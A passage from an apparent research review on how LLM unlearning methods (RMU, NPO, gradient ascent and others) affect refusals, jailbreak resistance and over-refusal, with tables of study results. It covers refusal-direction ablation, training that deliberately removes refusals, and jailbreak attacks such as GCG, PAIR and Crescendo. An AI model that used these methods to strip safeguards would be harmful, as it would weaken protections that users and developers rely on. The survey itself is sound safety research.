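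Ablating the refusal direction didn't restore the forgotten biology knowledge. Unlearning had lowered this copy's accuracy by about 39 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval excluded any gain above 1.4 points from the ablation. The knowledge wasn't gone, however, because ablating a different direction raised the copy's accuracy from 34.3% to 57.9%. The author computed that direction from the difference between the original and unlearned models' hidden states on forget-set prompts. In ILU-RMU, the forgetting and the refusals seem to be largely separate. This is the best single piece of evidence that a developer can suppress a subject without disturbing refusals elsewhere.

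The results for the other copies are less conclusive. In the RMU copy, ablation removed only some of the refusals. Refusals may have depended on more than one direction after unlearning, or the author's procedure may have estimated the right one poorly. The IDK-AP copy had no refusals left to remove. The GradDiff copy's measured refusal rate fell after ablation, but its text was too broken for the drop to be very informative, and the two NPO copies were too incoherent to test.

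The study covers one base model, one forgotten subject and only plain requests. It includes a single copy of the model for each method, so even the difference between IDK-AP and ILU-RMU may reflect the particular settings rather than the methods.

### Two models that rarely refused in the first place

Jiang and colleagues tested whether unlearning makes models safer. They ran the full SoSBench, with its 500 requests per subject, on two open chat models before and after RMU. The models were the small Zephyr-7B-beta and Mistral AI's larger Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. A lower violation rate means a safer model. The changes below are in percentage points, with 95% margins of error calculated from the published rates.

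| Subject | Zephyr before | Zephyr after | Change | Mixtral before | Mixtral after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 93.0% | 87.0% | −6.0 ± 3.7 | 79.2% | 57.2% | −22.0 ± 5.6 |
| Chemistry | 75.0% | 77.8% | +2.8 ± 5.3 | 67.0% | 65.8% | −1.2 ± 5.9 |
| Medicine | 91.0% | 90.6% | −0.4 ± 3.6 | 84.2% | 83.2% | −1.0 ± 4.6 |
| Pharmacology | 98.0% | 97.8% | −0.2 ± 1.8 | 96.0% | 97.4% | +1.4 ± 2.2 |
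| Physics | 91.4% | 92.2% | +0.8 ± 3.4 | 77.4% | 80.4% | +3.0 ± 5.1 |
| Psychology | 93.6% | 92.4% | −1.2 ± 3.2 | 79.6% | 80.8% | +1.2 ± 4.9 |
| Overall | 90.3% | 89.6% | −0.7 ± 1.5 | 80.6% | 77.5% | −3.1 ± 2.1 |

Only biology changed by more than its margin of error. Biology makes up a sixth of the requests, so Mixtral's 22-point fall there lowers the overall rate by about 3.7 points, more than the whole overall improvement. The combined rate for the other five subjects rose slightly. MMLU scores fell by about one point in each model, from 58.1% to 57.1% in Zephyr and from 68.2% to 67.1% in Mixtral, so neither model lost much general ability.

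The small rises are the figures that could indicate a loss of refusals. For a rate $p_1$ before unlearning and $p_2$ afterwards, each measured on $n$ requests, the standard error of the difference is approximately

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

Mixtral's refusal rate for physics rose from 0.774 to 0.804 on 500 requests. This 3-point rise is well within the 5.1-point margin of error (1.96 times the standard error of 2.6 points). Across the ten comparisons outside biology, the rate rose in five and fell in five, about what we'd expect if nothing had changed.

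This calculation probably overstates the error because it treats the two sets of replies as independent, although both versions of each model received the same requests. Mixtral's rise in physics amounts to 15 more violations. Chance would be a poor explanation if 15 replies changed from harmless to harmful and none changed the other way, but it would easily explain the rise if 60 became harmful and 45 became harmless. The published rates are consistent with both cases, and only the verdicts on individual requests could distinguish them.

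The judge, GPT-5, is another source of error. Its verdicts matched human ones 85% of the time in a separate check by Jiang and colleagues. If a judge makes similar mistakes on both versions, the measured difference between them will usually be smaller than the real one.

### How much erosion these models could reveal

Zephyr already gave violating replies to 90.3% of the requests before unlearning, so RMU had few harmless replies left to turn harmful. If a model has a violation rate of $p$ and unlearning turns a fraction $f$ of its harmless replies into harmful ones, the rate rises by $f(1-p)$. If a quarter of the harmless replies became harmful, a model that started at 2% would rise by 24.5 points, but one that started at 93.5% would rise by only 1.6 points, which would be hard to distinguish from sampling error.

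The 93.5% figure is Zephyr's average for medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. These four subjects exclude chemistry, which Jiang and colleagues describe as part of the unlearned knowledge, so they are the fairest test of refusals on other topics. Of the 2,000 requests in these subjects, Zephyr gave harmless replies to 130 before unlearning and 135 afterwards, while Mixtral gave harmless replies to 314 before and 291 afterwards.

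The test is still reasonable evidence that RMU didn't wipe out what little safety behaviour these two models had. A complete loss like IDK-AP's would have pushed both violation rates to 100%. Even at the upper end of the margins of error, each model would have lost only about a fifth of its harmless replies.

This is much weaker evidence about a well-trained model such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Some of the harmless replies may have come from ignorance rather than safety training. In a pilot study of five models, Jiang and colleagues found that most harmless replies came from models that claimed to know the relevant science, but such claims are only a rough guide to what a model knows. A lightly trained model's few refusals may also depend on different features of a request than the refusals of a model that declines almost everything. Mixtral is the more informative of the two models because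 it gave over twice as many harmless replies before unlearning.

The fall in biology violations doesn't necessarily mean that the model refused more often. A simpler explanation is that RMU adds junk to the hidden states only in hazardous contexts. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* reports this as a jump in the size of the hidden states at layer 8. Many of the biology replies that stopped violating policy were therefore probably broken output. This would also explain why violations in physics and psychology hardly changed. It would explain the results in medicine and pharmacology too, provided that the requests there didn't resemble the biology papers closely enough to trigger the jump.

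Jiang and colleagues conclude that the safety benefits of unlearning didn't transfer to other subjects. Their table supports that conclusion and shows no sign of a substantial safety cost in those subjects. Together with ILU-RMU's unchanged refusal rate, the table is modest evidence that RMU-type methods can leave refusals unaffected. The RMU copy from Scale AI is the exception, but we can't tell how serious it is without that model's refusal rate.

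### Jailbreaks

None of these measurements tested whether unlearning makes a model easier to jailbreak. Refusal rates on plain requests are a poor substitute for that test, as Jiang and colleagues showed in other experiments on ordinary models. They took a 300-request version of their benchmark and added strings that GCG had found by attacking a different model. They also tried prompts that required a particular output format or ruled out the usual refusal phrases.

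| Model | Plain requests | GCG strings | Forced format | Refusal phrases forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 23% | 30% | 28% | 19% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 28% | 88% | 80% | 84% |

The two models are only 5 points apart on plain requests but 58 points apart with the GCG strings. In an experiment with Crescendo, a jailbreak that builds up to the harmful request over several turns, even o4-mini's violation rate rose from 25% to 94.7%. An unlearned model that refuses 98% of AdvBench requests could therefore be as resistant to jailbreaks as the original or far less resistant. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether ILU-RMU reduces jailbreak resistance.

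Researchers have certainly attacked unlearned models with jailbreaks, but usually, like Łucki and colleagues, to recover the forgotten knowledge itself.

Some papers also use safety benchmarks to test unlearning that is meant to improve safety. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) compares its own method with RMU on StrongReject, JailbreakBench and WildJailbreak, three collections of harmful requests or jailbreaks. The resulting safety rates measure how well unlearning worked, so they can't also show an accidental side effect. The paper's separate experiments on WMDP are closer to the question here. It applies several versions of RMU to two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and then measures knowledge, mathematics and general ability, but not refusals.

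The most favourable jailbreak result has the same limitation. With only 100 training examples, Zhang and colleagues cut jailbreak success on harmful questions outside the training set from over 70% to under 10%. But their forget set consisted of harmful answers, and their training data also paired each harmful question with a safe reply. The result shows that an unlearning-type update can strengthen a model's defences when developers design it to do so, but not what happens when the forget set consists of virology papers.

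### Private, copyrighted and fictional text

There appear to be no comparable published refusal measurements for models that have unlearned private facts, copyrighted books or invented people. *MUSE* (2024), a benchmark for unlearning private and copyrighted text, doesn't test how models respond to harmful requests. The six properties it evaluates include whether a model still reproduces the text, keeps its other abilities and can withstand repeated removal requests.

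Privacy requests arrive one at a time, so a company might have to run unlearning on the same model repeatedly, and there is indirect evidence that this could be a problem. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) describes an experiment with 20 removal requests in a row. NPO ruined the model after only a few requests. RMU degraded it gradually, and the model's usefulness had dropped to around 75% by the last request. The incoherence of the NPO copies in the LessWrong study is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of those copies. RMU's slow decline is more worrying for refusals because, unlike a model that has obviously broken down, one that gets slightly worse with each request may stay in service while its refusals weaken. The experiment didn't test whether refusals weakened.

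NPO also damages untargeted knowledge more than RMU does. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) used a measure called the adversarial compression ratio, which is higher when a short, optimised prompt is enough to extract an answer. The median ratio for biology answers was 2.50 in the original Zephyr and fell to 1.25 after RMU, as intended. But it also fell to 2.00 in a copy that had used NPO to unlearn cybersecurity, not biology. On chemistry, which none of the forget sets included, RMU stayed close to the original while the NPO copies tended to decline. Refusal behaviour could respond differently from knowledge, but these findings agree with the SoSBench results for RMU and give us more reason to expect side effects from NPO.

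### Side effects on other behaviour

*Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a controlled test of whether unlearning biology can change unrelated behaviour. The researchers used a method similar to RMU to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity from Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B, with Wikitext as the retain set. On forget-set text, the method adds a chosen vector to the model's original hidden state. The vector was random in one version and, in another, represented a concept, such as truthfulness, that the researchers had already located in the model.

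The random vector had little effect on truthfulness. Zephyr's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions went from 39.0% to 38.4%, and Mistral's from 28.2% to 28.6%, while accuracy on the hazardous questions fell to about chance in both. The truthfulness vector raised the misconception scores to 44.9% for Zephyr and 34.1% for Mistral. Removing the truthfulness component from the forget-set states, a different form of unlearning, lowered them to 26.1% and 24.1%. The misconception questions weren't about bioweapons or hacking, so the update affected more than the knowledge it targeted.

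The effect on sentiment was larger. Zephyr correctly labelled 82.5% of negative film reviews before unlearning and 77.1% after unlearning with a random vector. It labelled only 43.9% correctly after unlearning with a vector pointing from negative towards positive sentiment. Its MMLU score was 54.8% with the sentiment vector and 55.8% with the random vector, so this measure of general ability barely reflected the change.

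Dang and colleagues also tested refusal in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using harmful requests from AdvBench and ordinary ones from Alpaca. They report that adding a refusal vector encourages refusals and removing the refusal component suppresses them. These effects were deliberate, whereas a developer using standard RMU picks the vector at random. The experiments therefore show that an update aimed at hazardous knowledge can change refusals elsewhere, but not that it usually does. For truthfulness and sentiment, the random vector had far less effect than the chosen ones.

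### The measurements side by side

The table includes only tests of harmful requests after the removal of ordinary knowledge, and all of them used plain requests. For Zephyr and Mixtral, the figures are averages across medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. A fall in the refusal rate means the model refused less often, and a rise in the violation rate means it gave more harmful answers.

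| Method | Base model | Forget subject | Safety test | Before | After | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILU-RMU | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Biology | AdvBench refusal rate | 98% | 98% | Good enough to score; some contradictory biology answers |
| RMU | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Biology | AdvBench refusal rate | 98% | Lower, no figure | Some contradictory biology answers |
| IDK-AP | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Biology | AdvBench refusal rate | 98% | 0% | Able to comply, but MMLU only 47.3% |
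| NPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Biology | AdvBench refusal rate | 98% | No usable figure | Broken output |
| NPO-ILU | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Biology | AdvBench refusal rate | 98% | No usable figure | Broken output |
| GradDiff | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Biology | AdvBench refusal rate | 98% | No usable figure | Broken output; MMLU at chance |
| RMU | Zephyr-7B-beta | Biology, chemistry and cyber | SoSBench violation rate | 93.5% | 93.3% | MMLU down 1.0 point |
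| RMU | Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | Biology, chemistry and cyber | SoSBench violation rate | 84.3% | 85.5% | MMLU down 1.1 points |

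## Experiments that vary what the model is made to forget

The measurements above come from models trained to forget hazardous biology, where any change in refusals was a side effect. Other researchers have put safety behaviour itself into the forget set. Some train a model to forget its own refusals, which then collapse. Others use similar loss functions to make a model forget harmful answers, in the hope that it will resist jailbreaks better, and this usually makes refusals more common.

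### Forgetting the refusals of one subject

Mushtaq and colleagues tried to remove refusals in one subject while keeping them in others. Their motivation was that a company building a medical chatbot may want a model that answers medical questions, but retraining a model for every such use is expensive.

For each of two subjects, they sent harmful requests to Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B and collected each model's refusals. These requests and refusals became the forget set for NPO, so the training data contained no harmful answers. The cybersecurity requests came from CyberSecEval, a benchmark of requests for help with cyberattacks, and produced 620 refusals from Mistral and 700 from Qwen. For physical safety, which the paper calls "safety", they used 637 requests that GPT-3.5 had selected from public collections of harmful prompts.

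The table gives each model's scores before and after unlearning one set of refusals. The first seven rows are refusal scores, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge.

| Test | Mistral before | Cybersecurity forgotten | Physical safety forgotten | Qwen before | Cybersecurity forgotten | Physical safety forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical safety | 94% | 64% | 36.6% | 98% | 91% | 18.3% |
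| Cybersecurity | 67% | 6% | 10% | 93% | 10% | 13% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 94.5% | 39.5% | 100% | 94.5% | 62% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 99% | 96.5% | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| Medical and legal | 45.8% | 39.6% | 16.7% | 41.7% | 41.7% | 33.3% |
| Privacy | 28% | 28% | 9.5% | 32% | 32% | 25% |
| Sensitive content | 22.8% | 23.7% | 16.7% | 35% | 24.6% | 7% |
| Over-refusal (XSTest) | 42% | 44.5% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 47% | 10.5% |
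| MMLU | 59.1% | 59.4% | 58.0% | 71.7% | 71.5% | 71.5% |

Making the models forget physical-safety refusals reduced refusals in some other subjects at least as much as in physical safety. Mistral lost 61% of its physical-safety refusals, 85% of its cybersecurity refusals, and about two thirds of its refusals on privacy and on medical and legal requests. Its cybersecurity refusals fell almost as low as when it was made to forget them directly. Qwen's cybersecurity score fell from 93% to 13%. The cybersecurity test had 100 requests, so sampling error can't explain falls this large.

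General ability hardly changed, partly because Mushtaq and colleagues kept only training checkpoints that had lost less than 3% on a sample of five MMLU subjects. A developer who used the same check would have approved both models, even though each had lost about 85% of its cybersecurity refusals.

Forgetting cybersecurity refusals had much milder side effects. Mistral's physical-safety score fell by 30 points, but its scores in the other five subjects changed by about 6 points or less. Qwen's largest side effect was a drop of about 10 points on sensitive content. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 114 requests, and a drop of that size would be within sampling error on such a test.

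The scoring rules affect what these falls mean. In five of the subjects, the judge's instructions counted a change of topic or a harmless answer to a harmful request as a refusal. Broken output would be more likely to raise the score than to lower it, so the falls probably reflect real attempts to answer. For bias and toxicity, any reply that wasn't biased or toxic counted as a refusal. One bias question describes a Muslim and a Jewish person running from a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. Mistral's fall from 96.5% to 39.5% means it gave biased answers to most such questions, which is a serious fault but not a loss of refusals in the usual sense. The cybersecurity scores are the clearest evidence on refusals.

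The over-refusal figures are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues measured 2.8% on XSTest for a lightly fine-tuned copy of the same Mistral release, against 42% here. The two groups must have scored the test differently or used different parts of it, so the 42% is useful only for comparison with the other figures in its row.

When Mushtaq and colleagues first tried to remove Qwen's physical-safety refusals with LoRA, the model kept refusing, but in computer code. It answered a question about putting a fork in a wall socket with a web server's "Forbidden" error, and another dangerous question with a short program that always returned "False". NPO had made the wording of the refusals less probable without making the model comply. They then trained all of Qwen's weights, which removed the refusals. This change in method may explain some of the difference between Qwen's two runs, but Mistral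 showed the same difference with LoRA in both.

### How forgetting refusals compares with learning harmful answers

Mushtaq and colleagues also fine-tuned both models to answer the requests they had refused, using harmful answers written by models with little or no safety training. For cybersecurity, this had a similar effect to unlearning. Mistral's cybersecurity score fell to 7.5% and its physical-safety score to 75%, slightly better than the 64% after unlearning.

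Fine-tuning on physical safety also had wide effects, lowering the cybersecurity scores to 17% for Mistral and 5% for Qwen, and the bias scores to 45% and 34.5%. Qwen's MMLU score fell from 71.7% to 65.5% after fine-tuning, compared with 71.5% after unlearning. Making a model forget refusals can therefore damage its safety about as much as training it on harmful answers, and the damage is harder to detect with a test of general ability.

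A model may start answering requests even though nobody has shown it any answers, because the probabilities of all possible replies to a request add up to 1. Making a refusal less probable therefore makes other replies more probable. Safety training often leaves a model able to write the harmful answer, and that answer may be the most probable reply after the refusal is suppressed, although Qwen's replies in code show that this isn't always the case.

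Mushtaq and colleagues call the spread of lost refusals "emergent misalignment". Betley and colleagues introduced the term in 2025 for a broader change, in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code began giving malicious replies to unrelated prompts. A model that starts answering requests for malware has become less safe, but it hasn't necessarily started to volunteer harmful advice. Apart from the bias and toxicity tests, these experiments measured only whether the models answered requests they used to refuse.

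In *Refusal Is Not an Option* (2025), Song, Kim and colleagues also reported severe losses of safety after unlearning. A Llama model's harmfulness scores rose 11-fold on average across four unlearning methods, and a Phi model's rate of unsafe replies rose 61.8-fold.

### Which refusals fall together

Mushtaq and colleagues looked for a way to use the original model to predict the spread. For each subject, they took 200 prompts and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each one. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, to get one "concept vector" per subject. Using cosine similarity, they compared the vectors for cybersecurity and physical safety with the hidden states of prompts from the other subjects. They did this at layer 5 because earlier work suggested that a model's early to middle layers begin to determine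 whether it refuses.

In Mistral, the cybersecurity vector was most similar to physical-safety prompts, while the physical-safety vector overlapped broadly with every other subject. The damage followed the same pattern, with cybersecurity unlearning mainly hurting physical safety and physical-safety unlearning hurting almost everything.

The match is suggestive, but it rests on only two interventions. It also doesn't explain the difference in size very well. Forgetting cybersecurity refusals lowered Mistral's physical-safety score by 30 points, while forgetting physical-safety refusals lowered its cybersecurity score by 57. Nor can cosine similarity show that the overlap caused the damage. The physical-safety requests came from several general collections of harmful prompts, so their refusals may have been more varied than refusals of hacking requests. Forgetting a more varied set would probably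 damage more refusals in other categories, whatever the overlap.

The effects also spread further during training. In the Qwen physical-safety run, the original and unlearned models' predictions for the first token of a reply increasingly diverged, on the untargeted subjects as well as the targeted one. The apparent scope of an intervention therefore depends on when the developer stops it.

### Adding refusals to the retain set

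To preserve refusals in the other subjects, Mushtaq and colleagues built a retain set with equal proportions of refusals from each of those subjects. They added harmless instructions from Alpaca so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything. They combined NPO on the physical-safety refusals with ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set, tried one, two or three retain examples per forget example, and reported the best results.

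| Model and test | Before unlearning | Physical safety forgotten | Same, with refusals retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, cybersecurity | 67% | 10% | 69.5% |
| Mistral, bias | 96.5% | 39.5% | 56.5% |
| Mistral, privacy | 28% | 9.5% | 18% |
| Qwen, cybersecurity | 93% | 13% | 55% |
| Qwen, bias | 100% | 62% | 70% |
| Qwen, sensitive content | 35% | 7% | 12.3% |

The repair fully restored Mistral's cybersecurity refusals but only about half of what Qwen had lost. Bias scores recovered even less, with Mistral regaining 17 of its 57 lost points and Qwen 8 of 38. Mushtaq and colleagues conclude that the repair can "largely, if not fully" restore alignment, which overstates these results. The repair did preserve the intended change, since the physical-safety scores stayed at 40.9% for Mistral and 16.1% for Qwen.

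The same retain set worked better with the fine-tuned models. Mistral's bias score recovered to 96%, and its cybersecurity score rose to 99%, far above the original 67%. Qwen's scores reached 85% and 75%, although its MMLU score fell further, to 63%. Refusals in the retain set may be less effective with NPO because NPO directly trains the model away from similar text. If so, they could work better in ordinary knowledge removal, where the forget set contains no refusals, but these experiments didn't test that.

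### Forgetting harmful answers as a defence

Other researchers use unlearning to make models safer. Ordinary refusal training teaches a model to recognise harmful requests, but a jailbreak can disguise them. Many different jailbreaks lead to similar answers, so a model that can no longer produce those answers should resist jailbreaks even when it fails to recognise the request as harmful.

In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether this protection extends to harms that weren't in the forget set. They split 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a benchmark for attacks on language models, evenly between training and testing. A version of Llama 3 without safety restrictions wrote the harmful answers, and GPT-4o wrote refusals. The training data also included 1,000 ordinary conversations to preserve general ability, but no jailbreaks.

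Their own method, Safe Unlearning, combines NPO on the harmful answers with ordinary refusal training, so its loss includes a refusal term. They compared it with refusal training alone and with two methods that had no refusal term, RMU and Circuit Breaker. Circuit Breaker makes the hidden states of harmful answers perpendicular to their original directions.

The table shows attack success rates on the 100 unseen requests and over-refusal on XSTest. In the PAIR attack, a second language model keeps rewriting the request until it works.

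| Model | Method | Plain requests | Hand-written jailbreaks | GCG | PAIR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No defence | 25% | 67.8% | 73% | 80% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal training | 17% | 54.3% | 68% | 69% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RMU | 0% | 0.5% | 8% | 9% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Circuit Breaker | 0% | 3.9% | 3% | 7% | 5.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Safe Unlearning | 0% | 0.8% | 4% | 15% | 29.6% |
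| Mistral-7B | No defence | 67% | 74.2% | 87% | 73% | 2.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Refusal training | 34% | 27.3% | 84% | 65% | 5.6% |
| Mistral-7B | RMU | 2% | 14.6% | 23% | 52% | 2.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Circuit Breaker | 0% | 7.4% | 1% | 19% | 10.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Safe Unlearning | 1% | 1.7% | 5% | 26% | 7.2% |

The unlearning methods did much better than refusal training, even on harms the unlearning hadn't covered. Model size made little difference. Safe Unlearning cut the success rate of hand-written jailbreaks from over 40% to under 1% on Qwen2.5 models with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The "no defence" models had also been fine-tuned on the ordinary conversations, which may have weakened their refusals a little, but not enough to explain a gap this large.

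A model can have an attack success rate near zero without refusing. Models trained with Circuit Breaker often answered jailbreaks with nonsense, which counts as safe in these figures. Models trained with Safe Unlearning usually refused in fluent language, but only because of the method's refusal term. When Zhang and colleagues removed that term, both models answered harmful requests with meaningless repetition such as "useruseruser". Their experiments show that forgetting harmful answers can stop a model from giving harmful help, but they don't show that forgetting alone strengthens refusals.

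### Why the effect spreads, and where it stops

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the protection against unseen harms. One is that the model represents different harmful answers similarly. When they plotted the final hidden states of harmful and harmless answers in two dimensions, the two formed separate clusters. Making the model forget some harmful answers could therefore affect others with similar representations. Such plots can exaggerate how separate two groups are, so this is weak evidence.

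The other explanation is that harmful answers share steps and phrases, such as using a false identity or opening with "Here's a plan". The token probabilities support this explanation more directly. After Safe Unlearning, the probability that Llama would begin its answer to one unseen harmful request with "Here" fell from 0.230 to about $10^{-11}$. In a reply about business etiquette in Japan, the probability of the same word barely changed, from 0.934 to 0.928. The model had learned to avoid the phrase only when responding to harmful requests. The unlearned Llama and Mistral models also kept related harmless knowledge, giving useful answers to 97% and 99%, respectively, of 100 questions on subjects such as how cash machines work.

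The protection was weakest where harmful answers have little in common. After Safe Unlearning, PAIR succeeded 15% of the time against Llama and 26% against Mistral, often with requests for persuasive writing. Arguments for a falsehood can vary much more than instructions for building a device. Zhang and colleagues also attacked the Llama model with GCG on 240 requests from a broader benchmark, 15 in each of 16 categories. The model failed on some requests involving subtle discrimination and on some whose harmfulness depends on the user's purpose or the developer's policy.

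Mushtaq and colleagues found a similar spread in the opposite direction. In both cases, a few hundred examples or fewer changed the model's behaviour well beyond the subjects they covered. When the forget set contains replies to harmful requests, unlearning cannot be expected to affect only the material in that set.

### Seven methods compared on safety and side effects

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The gains do not make up for the losses*, asked whether unlearning harmful answers can improve safety without making a model refuse too often or become less capable. Their benchmark, MUBENCH, uses 18 datasets and ten jailbreak methods. It counts only meaningful refusals as successes, not blank or irrelevant replies. It therefore tests refusals better than attack success rates that treat nonsense as safe.

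The forget set had 1,400 harmful question-answer pairs from BeaverTails, a collection covering 14 kinds of harm, and the retain data came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Zhao and colleagues stopped each run before the model could no longer reply meaningfully. Four of the seven methods were gradient ascent alone, gradient ascent with random replies ("mismatch"), NPO and RMU. The other three use task vectors. In the simplest version, a developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. Ethos and SKU are more selective versions of this.

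The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. MT-Bench is a conversation test that GPT-4o scores from 1 to 10.

| Method | AdvBench refusals | Jailbreak success, average | Over-refusal (XSTest) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.1% | 53.3% | 8.0% | 4.96 |
| Gradient ascent | 100% | 1.3% | 98.7% | 2.65 |
| Gradient ascent with mismatch | 99.9% | 12.5% | 99.7% | 3.55 |
| NPO | 99.4% | 39.3% | 54.8% | 4.07 |
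| RMU | 79.0% | 52.6% | 8.0% | 5.06 |
| Task vector | 100% | 25.6% | 46.0% | 4.17 |
| Ethos | 97.7% | 22.1% | 57.2% | 4.27 |
| SKU | 73.5% | 52.3% | 8.9% | 5.25 |

Gradient ascent produced by far the safest model, but that model refused almost every harmless question in XSTest and 56.3% of those in OKTest, another set of harmless questions that contain alarming words. Its conversation score nearly halved, while its average on the other ability tests, most of them multiple-choice, fell much less, from 51.3% to 47.9%. Every method that substantially raised refusals also raised over-refusal on XSTest to at least 46%. Part of the increase in safety therefore comes from the model becoming less willing to answer anything that looks sensitive.

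It is more surprising that these models refused at all, even though the forget set contained no refusals. Zhao and colleagues found that gradient ascent moved the hidden states of AdvBench requests that the original model had answered towards those of requests it had refused. The hidden states of harmless XSTest questions moved in the same direction. Training the model away from harmful answers apparently made it fall back on its existing tendency to refuse. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained without a refusal term produced repetitive text instead. The results most likely differ because Zhao and colleagues stopped their runs early, though the two groups also used different models and training data.

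The effect of unlearning on refusals also depends on the starting model. Gradient ascent raised AdvBench refusals only from 8.7% to 11.4% in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 and from 21.5% to 32.1% in Vicuna-7B, a chat model trained on shared conversations. Both models had been through ordinary fine-tuning but not preference training, which teaches a model to favor better replies over worse ones.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that unlearning significantly improves safety only in the preference-trained model, but their results for NPO contradict this on plain requests. NPO raised refusals on AdvBench from 8.7% to 98.9% in Mistral and from 21.5% to 76.2% in Vicuna. The increase in Mistral was fairly selective, since over-refusal reached only 11.6% and the MT-Bench score barely changed. But NPO gave little protection against jailbreaks, whose success rate against Mistral fell only from 87.0% to 75.7%.

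Unlearning harmful answers can make a model easier to jailbreak. Zhao and colleagues used gradient ascent to unlearn them in two versions of Zephyr-7B. Average jailbreak success fell from 74.2% to 60.6% in the version with preference training but rose from 77.0% to 84.9% in the version without it. The rise wasn't uniform across the ten attacks, since one became much less effective while others, including PAIR, became more effective.

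In MUBENCH, RMU had almost no effect on refusals, jailbreak success or hidden states, probably because the settings were too weak to change the model much. When Zhang and colleagues used RMU on similar content, no attack on Llama-3.1 succeeded more than 11% of the time on unseen requests, and most attacks on Mistral became far less successful. The MUBENCH result is therefore not evidence that RMU is safe. The original Llama-2 model also refused only 78% of AdvBench requests in MUBENCH, whereas Lyu and colleagues measured an attack success rate of just 0.19% for the same model and benchmark when they used its chat template. A different prompt format could explain the gap, in which case some of the increase in refusals came from restoring refusals that the model already had under normal use.

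### More recent defences

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a more targeted update in *SafeLLM*. Their system detects a harmful reply, finds the token that contributes most to the harm, and traces it to the layers that make it more probable. It then changes the weights in those layers while limiting the effect on harmless text. They trained on AdvBench and tested on other requests, including jailbroken requests from StrongReject.

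| Model | Original | Refusal training | DPO | SafeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79.7% | 66.1% | 21.9% | 6.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 84.1% | 71.5% | 24.5% | 7.9% |
| GPT-J-6B | 90.0% | 39.1% | 14.5% | 6.8% |

These attack success rates agree with those of Zhang and colleagues, who also found that methods that make harmful answers very improbable resist jailbreaks better than refusal training alone. They are weaker evidence about refusals. GPT-J is a pretrained model with no safety training, yet before any defence it gave harmful answers to only 10% of the plain StrongReject requests. Its other replies can't have been trained refusals, and were perhaps irrelevant or confused. The original Llama-2 model complied with 37% of plain AdvBench requests, again far above the rate that Lyu and colleagues found.

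Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, report refusal rates directly, and for newer models. They tested the models on harmful requests with jailbreaks attached, then fine-tuned the models again to see whether the refusals would last. Their method, FDCU, reduces changes to weights that matter for general ability. It also avoids changing weights that weren't contributing to the harmful output, because changing those could suppress the output without removing whatever produces it.

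| Model | Version | Refusals | Refusals after more fine-tuning | MMLU before more fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Original | 62.9% | 54.8% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Gradient ascent | 79.6% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | FDCU | 91.0% | 88.6% | 58.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Original | 79.6% | 70.7% | 66.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Gradient ascent | 86.9% | 78.6% | 63.4% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | FDCU | 93.9% | 91.7% | 65.8% |
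| Qwen3-8B | Original | 67.4% | 56.9% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Gradient ascent | 84.3% | 62.8% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | FDCU | 89.1% | 87.9% | 76.3% |

Both methods raised refusals in all three models. With gradient ascent, the Qwen models lost most of the increase after more fine-tuning, and Qwen2.5-3B ended only 3 points above the original model after the same fine-tuning. The increase from FDCU lasted. When the researchers allowed changes to the weights that FDCU normally avoids, Qwen2.5-3B still refused 90.5% of requests at first but only 81.2% after fine-tuning, so avoiding those weights seems to help the increase last, as intended.

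The refusal rate is the share of replies containing refusal words, a crude measure that can count a harmful answer as a refusal if it opens with an apology. A separate judge's harmfulness scores also improved, so the increases in refusals are probably real. The bigger problem is that the paper describes the forget set in one passage as descriptive statements about things mentioned in harmful instructions, and in another as harmful responses. Unlearning descriptions would be much closer to ordinary knowledge removal, which would make higher refusals a more surprising and useful result.

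### Why novels and personal data are a different case

What a model is made to forget can determine whether unlearning weakens or strengthens its refusals. Two experiments with NPO on Mistral-7B chat models show the sharpest contrast. Cybersecurity refusals fell from 67% to 10% when the forget set contained refusals, while AdvBench refusals rose from 8.7% to 98.9% when it contained harmful answers. The experiments used different releases of Mistral and different tests, but those differences are unlikely to explain such large changes in opposite directions.

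A short calculation shows why. Suppose $r$ is a refusal of a harmful request $q$, and $y$ is a forget-set reply to a prompt $x$. One small gradient-ascent step of size $\eta$ changes the refusal's log-probability by approximately

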